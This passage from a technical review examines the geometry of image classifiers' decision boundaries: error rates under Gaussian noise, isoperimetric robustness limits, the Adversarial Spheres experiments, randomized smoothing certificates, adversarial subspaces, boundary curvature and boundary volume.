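|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.081 | 0.159 |
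| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The CIFAR-10 prediction of 0.081 doesn't match its error rate of 0.21%, for which the formula gives a distance of 0.115. A distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%. The prediction may include other wrong labels, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. For another CIFAR-10 image, the network misclassified about 1.7% of copies at σ = 0.05, which implies a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12.

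The PGD attack in the ImageNet slice targeted one wrong label, "miniature poodle", so the slice does not show the nearest error. An untargeted attack found an error only 0.024 from the same image, a tenth of the predicted distance. If the boundary were flat and that close, the network would misclassify 38% of the noisy copies.

Curvature can produce such a mismatch, because noise moves an image about σ√d sideways, and the boundary can curve away over that distance. Suppose the mislabelled region on CIFAR-10 is a ball whose surface is 0.23 from the image, and σ = 0.1. A flat boundary at that distance would give an error rate of 1%. If the ball's radius is 230, the error rate is 0.14%, and the formula gives a distance of 0.30, which is too large. If the radius is 23, the error rate is around 10⁻¹⁹, so sampling would practically never find an error.

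The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was also an exception to the pattern. It was much more robust than an ordinary network to small ℓ∞ perturbations, but less accurate under noise of σ = 0.3 (78.2% compared with 96.9%). This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that adversarial training on MNIST brought the boundary closer in random directions. Ford and colleagues attribute the exception to the network rounding pixels towards black or white, which makes it far from linear.

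On ImageNet, noise exposed defences that only appeared to work. Ford and colleagues tested several that had made gradient-based attacks fail by producing misleading gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None reduced the error rate under Gaussian noise, which is measured without gradients and so can't be affected by misleading ones.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The half-space formula estimates the distance from the unaltered image to the decision boundary. A version of it holds for the noisy copies, whatever the shape of the boundary.

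The classical isoperimetric problem asks which shape encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter, and the answer is a circle. The Gaussian version asks which set of errors, containing a given share μ of the noisy copies, has the fewest other copies close to it. The answer is a half-space. In symbols, if E is the set of errors and η is the noise, then

P( x + η is within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( ε/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) )

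with equality when E is a half-space. The right-hand side reaches 1/2 at ε = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), so at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, half are within 0.23 and 99% are within 0.47.

The result is easiest to understand for a half-space. Whether a noisy copy lands in it depends only on the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, which varies by only about σ. Moving almost any copy a few σ toward the boundary therefore takes it across, even though a typical copy is σ√d from the unaltered image.

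If the same share of errors took any other shape, such as many scattered pockets, no more of the noisy copies could be at a safe distance from the errors.

The inequality does not apply to the unaltered image. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would land beyond that distance and be misclassified. A typical noisy copy would be only 0.16 from an error, but the image itself would be 5.71 from one. Estimating the image's distance from the error rate therefore requires an assumption about the boundary's shape.

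Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from noisy copies to the nearest error for five networks and found that it was already close to the inequality's limit. Such networks can become more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors on them. This is hard. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

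### Adversarial Spheres

A similar inequality holds for data spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset to study it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier only has to tell whether a point's distance from the center is above or below some value between the two radii.

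A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. A modified PGD attack, which keeps each point on its sphere by rescaling it to its original length after every step, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

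These errors are on the data manifold, so directions that leave the manifold cannot explain them. The distance of 0.18 is less striking given that even the best possible boundary, a sphere of radius 1.15, is only 0.15 from either class. But reaching that boundary requires leaving the spheres, and a perfect classifier would make no errors on them.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. It squares its hidden units, and its boundary is an ellipsoid,

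α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect only if every αᵢ is between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. (The paper gives 325 in one place and 394 in another.) For a random point, the sum averages over all the coefficients, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients. With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

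Gilmer and colleagues proved that if any classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

For a given error rate, the set of errors farthest from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a plane. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap containing 1% of the area extends nearly to the equator. For d = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require reducing the error rate to about 2 in a million.

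The experiment covered 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data. The distance was close to this limit in every network whose error rate was high enough to measure. Architecture made little difference, even though the designs ranged from the simple squaring network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters.

### Too few points or too many directions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles combined densely sampled manifolds with a high codimension. Each sphere, by contrast, has dimension 499 and codimension 1, and 50 million points sample it very sparsely. A nearest-neighbour classifier is guaranteed to label even the unaltered points correctly only if every point has a training point of its own class within 0.3, which would take more than 10²⁶⁰ training points.

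The experiments therefore show different causes of vulnerability. On the circles, networks fail in directions about which the data give no information. On the spheres, the data do vary in the directions where networks fail, but the sample is too sparse to correct every error.

However, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that a modest number of training points, though sparse, is enough for a nearly perfect robust classifier on such spheres when d is large. Their method links every pair of points closer than a chosen threshold and derives features from the resulting graph. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore links all the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated,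 and a small perturbation doesn't change this pattern.

Nearest neighbour fails on the same data. A random outer point is about 1.64 from the inner training points but 1.84 from the other outer ones, so nearest neighbour usually mislabels it. The accuracy achievable with a given sample size depends heavily on the learning method, which a limit based only on the number of points would not account for.

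### Limits that apply to every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the isoperimetric argument to images in the unit cube, where every pixel value is between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other labels then occupy at least half, and expanding their region by ε covers almost the whole cube. Only the tiny volume left over is safe for the class. If U is the highest probability density of the class, relative to an even spread over the cube, then a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε with probability at least

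1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For evenly spread data, U = 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is 99.97%. The formula doesn't contain d, although the diagonal of the cube grows like √d and is 55 for CIFAR-10.

The result depends heavily on U. At ε = 0.5, the formula gives a probability above zero only if U is less than about 15. In such a class, no kind of image could be more than about 15 times as common as it is among random pixels, so the images would look like television static. If a class filled a smaller cube, with each pixel value restricted to half its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10, and the formula would give no guarantee unless ε exceeded 18.

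*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits on robustness that apply even to classifiers that make no errors on unperturbed images. If an image of one class is within ε of an image of another, an attacker can turn one into the other, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two under attack. If the images of two equally common classes are paired so that as many pairs as possible are within ε, the error rate under attack is at least half the share of pairs within ε.

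This limit is zero if the classes are far enough apart. In the CIFAR-10 training images that Yang and colleagues measured, the classes are far enough apart for the usual ε.

Dohmatob also gave a limit that depends only on how tightly each class clusters around a centre. Let α(t) be a bound on the share of a class more than t from its centre, and let D be the distance between the two centres. For ε ≥ D, every classifier's error rate under attack is at least

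1/2 − α((ε − D)/2)

For large ε, the paper's bound approaches the 50% error rate of random guessing, but it applies only when ε is larger than the distance between the class centres. For two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is above zero only when the ℓ∞ budget ε exceeds that distance by 0.87. This is most of a pixel's range, so the bound has little bearing on perturbations that people cannot see.

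### Why natural images may escape these limits

All the isoperimetric arguments require spread-out data. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that these arguments rely on most points in a high-dimensional region being close to its boundary. If natural images are instead near the centre of their class's region, the arguments don't explain why small perturbations cause misclassification.

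To test how robust an MNIST classifier could be, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the images but is at an average distance of 6.59 from them. They did this by placing it along a direction in which the digits vary widely. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not prevent a network with similar accuracy from being about five times as robust.

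Shafahi and colleagues concluded that dimension alone does not set the limit. Enlarging each MNIST pixel into a b × b block multiplies the best achievable ℓ2 robustness by exactly b, so the image is no easier to attack relative to its ℓ2 norm. They also found that an adversarially trained network was far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, than on 56 × 56 MNIST, which has 3,136. They suggested that natural photographs are more varied and so have a lower U. This is plausible, but they did not measure U for either dataset, and a harder classification task could produce the same difference.

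Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the argument around and asked what robustness requires of the data. They proved that if a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under ℓ2 perturbations of size ε, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ inside a set of volume at most

C · exp(−dε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class, and all data lie in a ball of radius 1. The safe points must be at least ε inside that region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all its volume. For example, shrinking a ball of radius 1 to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it.

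Concentration alone is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues added a condition on separation. Suppose at least a fraction 1 − δ of each class lies in that class's own set, and at most a fraction γ lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack. When δ = γ = 0, the condition essentially requires the classes to be more than 2ε apart, which is also the condition for the decision axis to be robust.

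They gave an example on a sphere where the limit of Shafahi and colleagues places no constraint on robustness. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with a density that rises without bound towards P, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between the classes is robust in high dimensions, because almost all of the evenly spread class is far from P and a perturbation of 0.01 can move only about a tenth of the concentrated class across the boundary.

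These results show that robust classifiers can exist, but not that training will find one or that the classes in real photographs meet the separation condition at a useful ε.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

Noise can also guarantee a lower bound on boundary distance for a modified classifier. Randomized smoothing replaces a network f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input. Region classification, the defence that the OptMargin attack defeated, also takes a majority vote over noisy copies, but it was proposed without a proof of such a bound.

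Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. Suppose f gives the most common label to noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

When only p_A is known, setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). This is the half-space formula with p_A in place of 1 − μ.

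The half-space appears because it is the worst case. Moving the input by a vector v also moves the cloud of noisy copies by v. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share p_A of the original cloud, the share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to v. That classifier gives the label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖₂/σ) of the moved cloud, which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier keeps at least as large a share, so the result requires no assumption about the network's boundary.

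For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "panda". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that label is at least about 98.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, g labels every image within a distance of 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15 of the original "panda".

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to f itself. The network could label nearly all noisy copies correctly and still mislabel the original image, or have errors arbitrarily close to it. The vote therefore has to serve as the classifier, which means running the network many times for each prediction. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the vote was too close to call for 12% of images with 100 copies, and for 1% with 10,000 copies.

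The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius certified with 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ permits a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images and certified 500 test images, which took 110 seconds per image. The table gives the best σ they found for each radius.

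| ℓ2 radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at that radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These figures date from 2019 and may not match the current record. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-sized ImageNet images. The radii are also small in other norms. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to size 0.5/√d, which for ImageNet is about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

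If only p_A and p_B are known about the network, no method can certify a larger region than this ball. Using the structure of the data can extend the guarantee in some directions. Pal and colleagues built a classifier for data near a union of low-dimensional flat subspaces. It represents each input as a combination of a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. It uses the same set of training images throughout a many-sided region around the input, so the label stays the same there too. This region can extend much farther in some directions than in others.

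On MNIST images scaled to length 1, the accuracy that smoothing could certify fell below 10%, the level expected from guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. Attacks restricted to the many-sided regions reduced the smoothed network's actual accuracy below 10% at a radius of about 0.4. The subspace classifier kept its labels under these attacks, but the restriction favours it because its labels cannot change inside those regions. Smoothing certified some perturbations that the subspace method did not, and Pal and colleagues combined the two by smoothing the subspace classifier.

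## The shape of the boundary close to an input

The distance to the nearest error does not indicate how many other directions lead to errors almost as close, so Paiton and colleagues searched for close boundary points in up to 50 perpendicular directions from the same image. They also measured how sharply the boundary bends at such points.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

The search builds up a subspace one direction at a time:

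1. Find the shortest perturbation δ₁ that changes the label.
2. Find the shortest perturbation δ₂ that is perpendicular to δ₁ and changes the label.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Draw 100 random directions in the subspace spanned by the first m perturbations, and locate the boundary along each by binary search.

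The space spanned by such perturbations is called an adversarial subspace. To find each one, the search minimises

1/L(x + δ, y) + c · ‖δ‖₂

where L is the loss for the correct label y. The first term favours perturbations that raise the loss, and the second favours short ones. The search adjusts the weight c as it runs, and only accepts perturbations that change the label and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

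Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks labelled correctly. They compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at ε = 0.5. The table shows how many of these images were within a given ℓ2 distance of a ResNet-50's boundary. These counts follow from the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report for each perturbation length.

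| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For 89 of the 100 images, the ordinary network made errors within a distance of 0.25 in ten perpendicular directions. Its perturbations became visible only beyond the 50th direction. For the adversarially trained network, they became visible at about the 20th, because its boundary was much farther away. Paiton and colleagues measured a clear increase in boundary distances after adversarial training and report it in their main text, although they write in their abstract that the distances "reduce".

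The distance grew more slowly than the number of dimensions, and the boundary was usually close between the axes too. For one image, it was on average 0.093 away in random directions within the 50-dimensional subspace. Paiton and colleagues also divided the farthest distance in a random direction by the farthest distance along an axis. A high ratio would mean that the boundary is farther away between the axes than along them. High ratios occurred in some subspaces but were uncommon, and the ratios were lower for the adversarially trained network.

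The results differed little between the two architectures and much more between training methods. On MNIST, five networks trained from different random starting weights also gave very similar results. The boundary was much farther from the MNIST images than from the CIFAR-10 images. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions, probably because most pixels in these images are already at the limit of their range.

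To produce these results, the boundary must bend or consist of many pieces that face in different directions. If the nearest boundary were a plane, δ₁ would be perpendicular to it, and every direction perpendicular to δ₁ would run parallel to the plane and never reach it. CIFAR-10 has nine other classes, so even if the boundary with each were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions. An imperfect search could find more by approaching the same plane at a slant several times. But if it found ten mutually perpendicular directions of equal length t this way, the plane would be only t/√10 away, less than a third of the distance found. An error that large is unlikely, because the lengths found for δ₁ agree with the distances from other attacks.

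Like any attack, the search gives only upper bounds on distance. It is also greedy, taking the best direction available at each step, although a slightly worse first choice might have led to closer boundaries later. And 50 directions are few out of 3,072, so the results do not show how many close directions there are in total. The set of random directions is also incomplete, because the discarding described earlier removed up to 60% of them for the ordinary network.

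### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch and colleagues measured how the average distance to the boundary changed during training. They estimated it with DeepFool for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the distance was very small before training and rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell for most of the remaining 39 epochs and never returned to its early peak. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary.

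Mickisch and colleagues found no clear reason why the average distance to the decision boundary fell during ordinary training. Overfitting does not explain it well, because much of the fall happened while the test error was still improving. The network was also large enough to keep the boundary farther away, since the same architecture kept most of its early distance when they replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples. On MNIST, this adversarial training raised the average ℓ2 distance to nearly twice that of the ordinary network.

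Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it shrank further during training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss penalises these mistakes and so moves the boundary towards the misclassified images. Once the boundary has passed such an image, the network labels it correctly, but the image is still very close to the boundary. This explains only part of the decrease in distance, since the boundary also approached images that were already correctly classified.

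### Are the errors in isolated pockets?

In adversarial subspaces, the boundary was usually about as close in directions between the 50 perturbations as along the perturbations themselves, at least among the directions that Paiton and colleagues kept. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples form isolated pockets. If each perturbation had led to a separate pocket, most directions between them would miss the pockets, and the label would change much farther away or not at all.

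A neural network's scores are continuous functions of the input, so if a wrong class has strictly the highest score at some point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. Each error therefore belongs to a region with some volume. The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true, because every interval on the number line also contains irrational numbers. It remains to be determined whether the regions of error are small and separate.

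Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added Gaussian noise to adversarial examples. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbations to move every example out of the region of errors. He et al. found that even small random steps usually restored the label, but their examples came from an attack that stops just past the boundary.

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) looked for paths between pairs of images that an ImageNet network gave the same label. In one test, each pair consisted of a real image and an adversarial example made from a picture of something else. Their method starts with the straight line between the two images. If part of the line has a different label, the method moves the midpoint to the nearest point with the shared label, then repeats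 this for each half.

The method found a path for all 1,000 pairs, and on average the paths were about 0.01% longer than a straight line. So an image that the network wrongly labels "puma" is in the same connected region as images of real pumas. The method checks the label only at closely spaced points, so it could miss a narrow gap between them.

The pocket hypothesis is still right that adversarial examples are rare among random perturbations, but they can be rare without being isolated. By the √(d/m) relation, a random step on CIFAR-10 has to be about eight times as long as a step within a given 50-dimensional subspace to move equally far along that subspace. A large connected region of errors can therefore be close to an image and still be very hard to find by random sampling.

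### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried to estimate the dimension of adversarial regions from the distances between an input and nearby data. Let P(r) be the share of the data within distance r of an input x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of x is the limit of

r · P′(r) / P(r)

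as r approaches zero. If the data evenly fill a k-dimensional surface around x, then P(r) is proportional to rᵏ and the LID is k. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to r_q to the q nearest data points:

LID ≈ −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ / r_q) ]

For an evenly filled surface, the average logarithm is about −1/k, so the estimate is again k. They measured the distances from an input's activations in each layer of a network to those of other images, usually the 20 nearest of 100 unaltered images, and trained a detector on the estimates from all layers.

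On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 98.9% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 82.4% for FGSM. This score is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial example a higher rating than a random unaltered or noisy image, so guessing would score 50%. A detector trained only on FGSM examples still scored 93.3% on the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attack designed to keep the LID low failed on all the images when the detector used every layer.

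However, the estimates became useful only in the network's later, fully connected layers, not in pixel space. They also use distances to unaltered images, so they describe how ordinary data are arranged around an adversarial example, not how many dimensions the region of errors has. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that the method was unreliable when the attack aimed for different levels of confidence in the wrong label, and ineffective against adversarial examples made for a different network. A high LID may therefore be a feature of particular attacks, and it is weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary than direct searches are.

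### Principal curvature

A boundary can bend by different amounts in different directions. To measure this, take a point on the boundary and the normal direction N there, scaled to length 1. As one moves along the boundary in a direction v, N tilts. The shape operator s gives the rate of this tilt:

s(v) = −(rate of change of N in the direction v)

In some directions, N tilts exactly along the line of movement. These principal directions are the eigenvectors of s, and the rates of tilt along them, called the principal curvatures, are its eigenvalues. The boundary has dimension d − 1, so each point has d − 1 principal curvatures, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10.

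On a sphere of radius R, moving a distance t in any direction turns the normal by t/R radians, so every principal curvature has magnitude 1/R. A cylinder of the same radius has curvature of magnitude 1/R around its circumference and zero along its length.

For a network, the boundary between classes i and j is the set of points where F = gᵢ − gⱼ is zero. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of F and v is a unit vector along the boundary, the curvature in that direction has size

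|vᵀHv| / ‖∇F‖₂

For example, F = ‖x‖₂² − R² is zero on a sphere. Here H is twice the identity matrix and the gradient has length 2R, so the formula gives 2/(2R) = 1/R.

In the papers discussed here, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the input, as a sphere does around its centre, and negative where the region of errors bulges towards the input. Positive curvature brings the boundary closer in sideways directions, and negative curvature moves it farther away.

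### Curvature close to images

Networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained versions with the smooth ELU function instead. They measured the curvature at boundary points around 50 test images, in the first ten adversarial directions from each.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. For ordinary networks, the average curvature tended to be negative. The boundary curved more strongly near adversarial examples than at points between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, but more so near the images.

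The boundary curved much more strongly within adversarial subspaces than within random ones. The difference between ordinary and adversarial training was also smaller in random subspaces. This is because the curvature in a random direction is close to the average of all the principal curvatures. If 200 of the 3,071 principal curvatures were equal to 1 and the rest were zero, the curvature in a typical random direction would be only about 0.07. A boundary can therefore bend sharply in hundreds of directions and still look almost flat in slices along random directions.

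Fawzi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and Network in Network. They calculated the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point they could find for each of 1,000 images. Most were close to zero. A few were large in magnitude, and these were more often negative. The researchers called this a fundamental asymmetry of deep networks' decision boundaries.

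Part of the asymmetry could come from measuring curvature at the point of the boundary nearest to an image. No positive curvature there can exceed 1/r*, because if the boundary curved around the image more tightly than that, another part of it would be closer. Negative curvature has no such limit, so the measurements could lean towards negative values even if positive and negative curvature were equally common on the rest of the boundary.

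### Curved directions that images share

Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether the boundary bends in the same directions around different images. They took the directions in which the boundary curved most around 100 training images, combined them and kept the 200 that best represented the whole set. Around images not used in this selection, the boundary was again much more curved in the leading shared directions than in random ones.

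The LeNet network made many more errors when noise was within this 200-dimensional subspace than when noise of the same length was outside it. For each kind of vector, the next table gives the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace, calculated from the lengths that Fawzi and colleagues report.

| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 6% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 41% | 36% |
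| Difference between two images | 1% | 1% |

Random directions have about 6.5% of their squared length in the subspace, as expected, because it has 6.5% of the input dimensions. Adversarial perturbations have about six times that share. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that the network is vulnerable in the subspace and has learned to ignore changes outside it. The second claim is too strong, because 59% to 64% of the squared length of the adversarial perturbations was outside the subspace.

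*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a more direct test. An attack succeeded on 28.0% of inputs. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in a small subspace calculated from the network reduced the success rate to 9.2%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same size reduced it only to 25.4%.

Shared directions can also explain universal perturbations, single perturbations that change the labels of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) analysed two models of the boundary in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, setting r* to 1 for every image. In the first, the boundary near each image is flat, and all the normals lie in one m-dimensional subspace. There is then a universal perturbation with a length of order √m. The normals of real networks span too many dimensions for this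 model to explain how short their universal perturbations are.

In the second model, the boundaries around nearly all images have a positive curvature of at least κ in most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace. A random vector from that subspace is then likely to change the labels of at least a share 1 − p of the images if its length is

√(2 log(2/p) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

For m = 100, κ = 0.1 and p = 0.1, this gives a length of 5.6. For the same m and p, the theorem for flat boundaries guarantees only a length of about 165. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found directions of shared positive curvature in trained networks. Their finding is compatible with the bias towards negative curvature that Fawzi and colleagues reported, since a boundary can wrap around an image in some directions and bulge towards it in others.

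### Does a flatter boundary mean a more robust network?

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) examined how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply, and slices through the input space showed that the decision boundary had become flatter and farther from the images.

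They also derived a relation between the loss and r*. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the label changes. Let g be its gradient at the input and ν the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. If a quadratic function approximates the loss well around the input, then

r* ≥ (‖g‖₂ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1 )

With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, the bound is 1 when the loss is linear, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.2 when ν = 40. Curvature makes the loss rise faster than the gradient alone predicts, so the loss reaches the threshold at a shorter distance. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the most curved direction. In the CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between these two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

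A flatter loss also reduces the advantage of multi-step attacks over single-step ones. With ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient, and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

These robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The two findings are compatible because a linear function with a steep gradient is already fragile, and adding curvature can make it more fragile.

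The loss can curve even when the boundary is flat, as in logistic regression. But *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) measures the boundary itself and also reports higher curvature in ordinary networks than in robust ones, for every architecture it covers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is only a correlation, but networks trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss also become more robust, which suggests that flattening contributes to robustness.

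### The dispute over curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that two earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, one from Poole and colleagues (2016) and one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis. Both formulas remove the components of the full d × d matrix H along the normal and take the eigenvalues of what remains. Paiton and colleagues instead describe the boundary with d − 1 coordinates before calculating its curvature. They tested all three formulas on spheres in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, and only their own always gave 1/R, the correct curvature for a sphere of radius R.

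The test shows a smaller problem with the formula of Poole and colleagues than it seems to. The formula's average error was 1/(dR) in all nine cases, exactly what one would expect if d − 1 of the eigenvalues were correct and the last were zero. The zero belongs to the normal direction, which does not lie along the boundary, so one can leave it out. Even if included, it would hardly affect an average over 3,072 values.

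The formula printed in the thesis is wrong because it does not scale the gradient to length 1 before removing the normal component. But this mistake doesn't explain the size of the errors that Paiton and colleagues report. For a sphere of radius 1, the printed formula gives average errors of 4, 1.6 and 0.8 in the three dimensions, whereas they report 24, 72 and about 150. Subtracting the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the matrix reproduces their figures, so their test may contain a coding error.

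Fawzi and colleagues printed the same unscaled formula, but this could be a misprint. Their main finding, that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and curved in a few, agrees with what Paiton and colleagues found using the new method.

### How much boundary there is near the data

In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko measured the volume of the decision boundary close to the data. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so its volume is the counterpart of a surface's area. A boundary that twists and folds has more volume than a smooth one in the same region.

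Nobody can measure this volume directly in thousands of dimensions, but one can estimate the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. According to a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939, a layer that extends a small distance ε on both sides has a volume of about

2ε × (volume of the boundary)

Curvature adds only terms in ε³ and higher powers.

Burfitt and colleagues estimated the layer's volume by Monte Carlo sampling. They drew 100,000 random points from small cubes around training images and counted how many changed label after an FGSM step of 0.002 to 0.003. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of samples, not on the dimension. With 100,000 points, the chance that the estimated share of label changes is off by more than one percentage point is about 2 in a billion. They repeated the procedure around points where straight lines between training images of different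 classes cross the boundary.

They compared networks trained with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to reduce overfitting. They trained ten networks at each setting, with rates from 0 to 50% in the last hidden layer. In convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary volume near training images was generally lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The boundary volume between the classes tended to rise with the dropout rate.

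Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the boundary's volume near training images kept falling as dropout increased, even after test accuracy began to decline, so a smaller boundary does not reliably mean a more accurate network.

Using FGSM also complicates the measurements. If a flat boundary's normal points in a random direction, an ℓ∞ step of ε can cross the boundary from up to about 0.8√d · ε away in the ℓ2 norm. For CIFAR-10, a step of 0.0025 can reach a boundary about 0.11 away, which is about the typical distance from an image to the ordinary ResNet-50's nearest boundary. The layer is therefore thicker than ε in the ℓ2 norm. Its thickness also depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels, so dropout could change the result without changing the boundary's volume.

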